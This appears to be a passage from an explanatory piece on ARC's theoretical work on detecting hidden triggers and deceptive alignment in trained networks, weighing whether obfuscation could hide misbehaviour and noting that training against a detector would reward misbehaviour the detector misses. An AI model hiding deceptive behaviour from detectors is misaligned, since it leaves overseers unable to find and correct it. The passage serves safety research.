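Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce their exact construction, but they find informal obfuscation plausible. Because trained networks are hard to read, ARC concludes that obfuscation could arguably make deceptive alignment harder to detect in practice.

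The difficulty people have had so far in reading trained networks is not good evidence that the theorem applies to them, because the theorem rules out every efficient algorithm. An automated search might succeed where people have failed, especially if its explanations don't have to be readable. Training also involves no attacker trying to hide something. It cannot efficiently learn a PRF from labelled examples, and it gets almost no signal from a single trigger among 2^n inputs.

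However, training a model against a detector would create pressure to hide misbehaviour, because it would reward misbehaviour that the detector missed. ARC eventually wants to train models against its own estimates, so it needs an estimator that stays accurate under this pressure.

The absence of iO in trained networks also would not show that their mechanisms are easy to distinguish. Nobody obfuscated the Fermat test, yet mathematicians took a long time to find an efficient test that separates primes from Carmichael numbers. Evidence about trained networks will have to come from attempts to explain them, and in 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest ones to its own standard.
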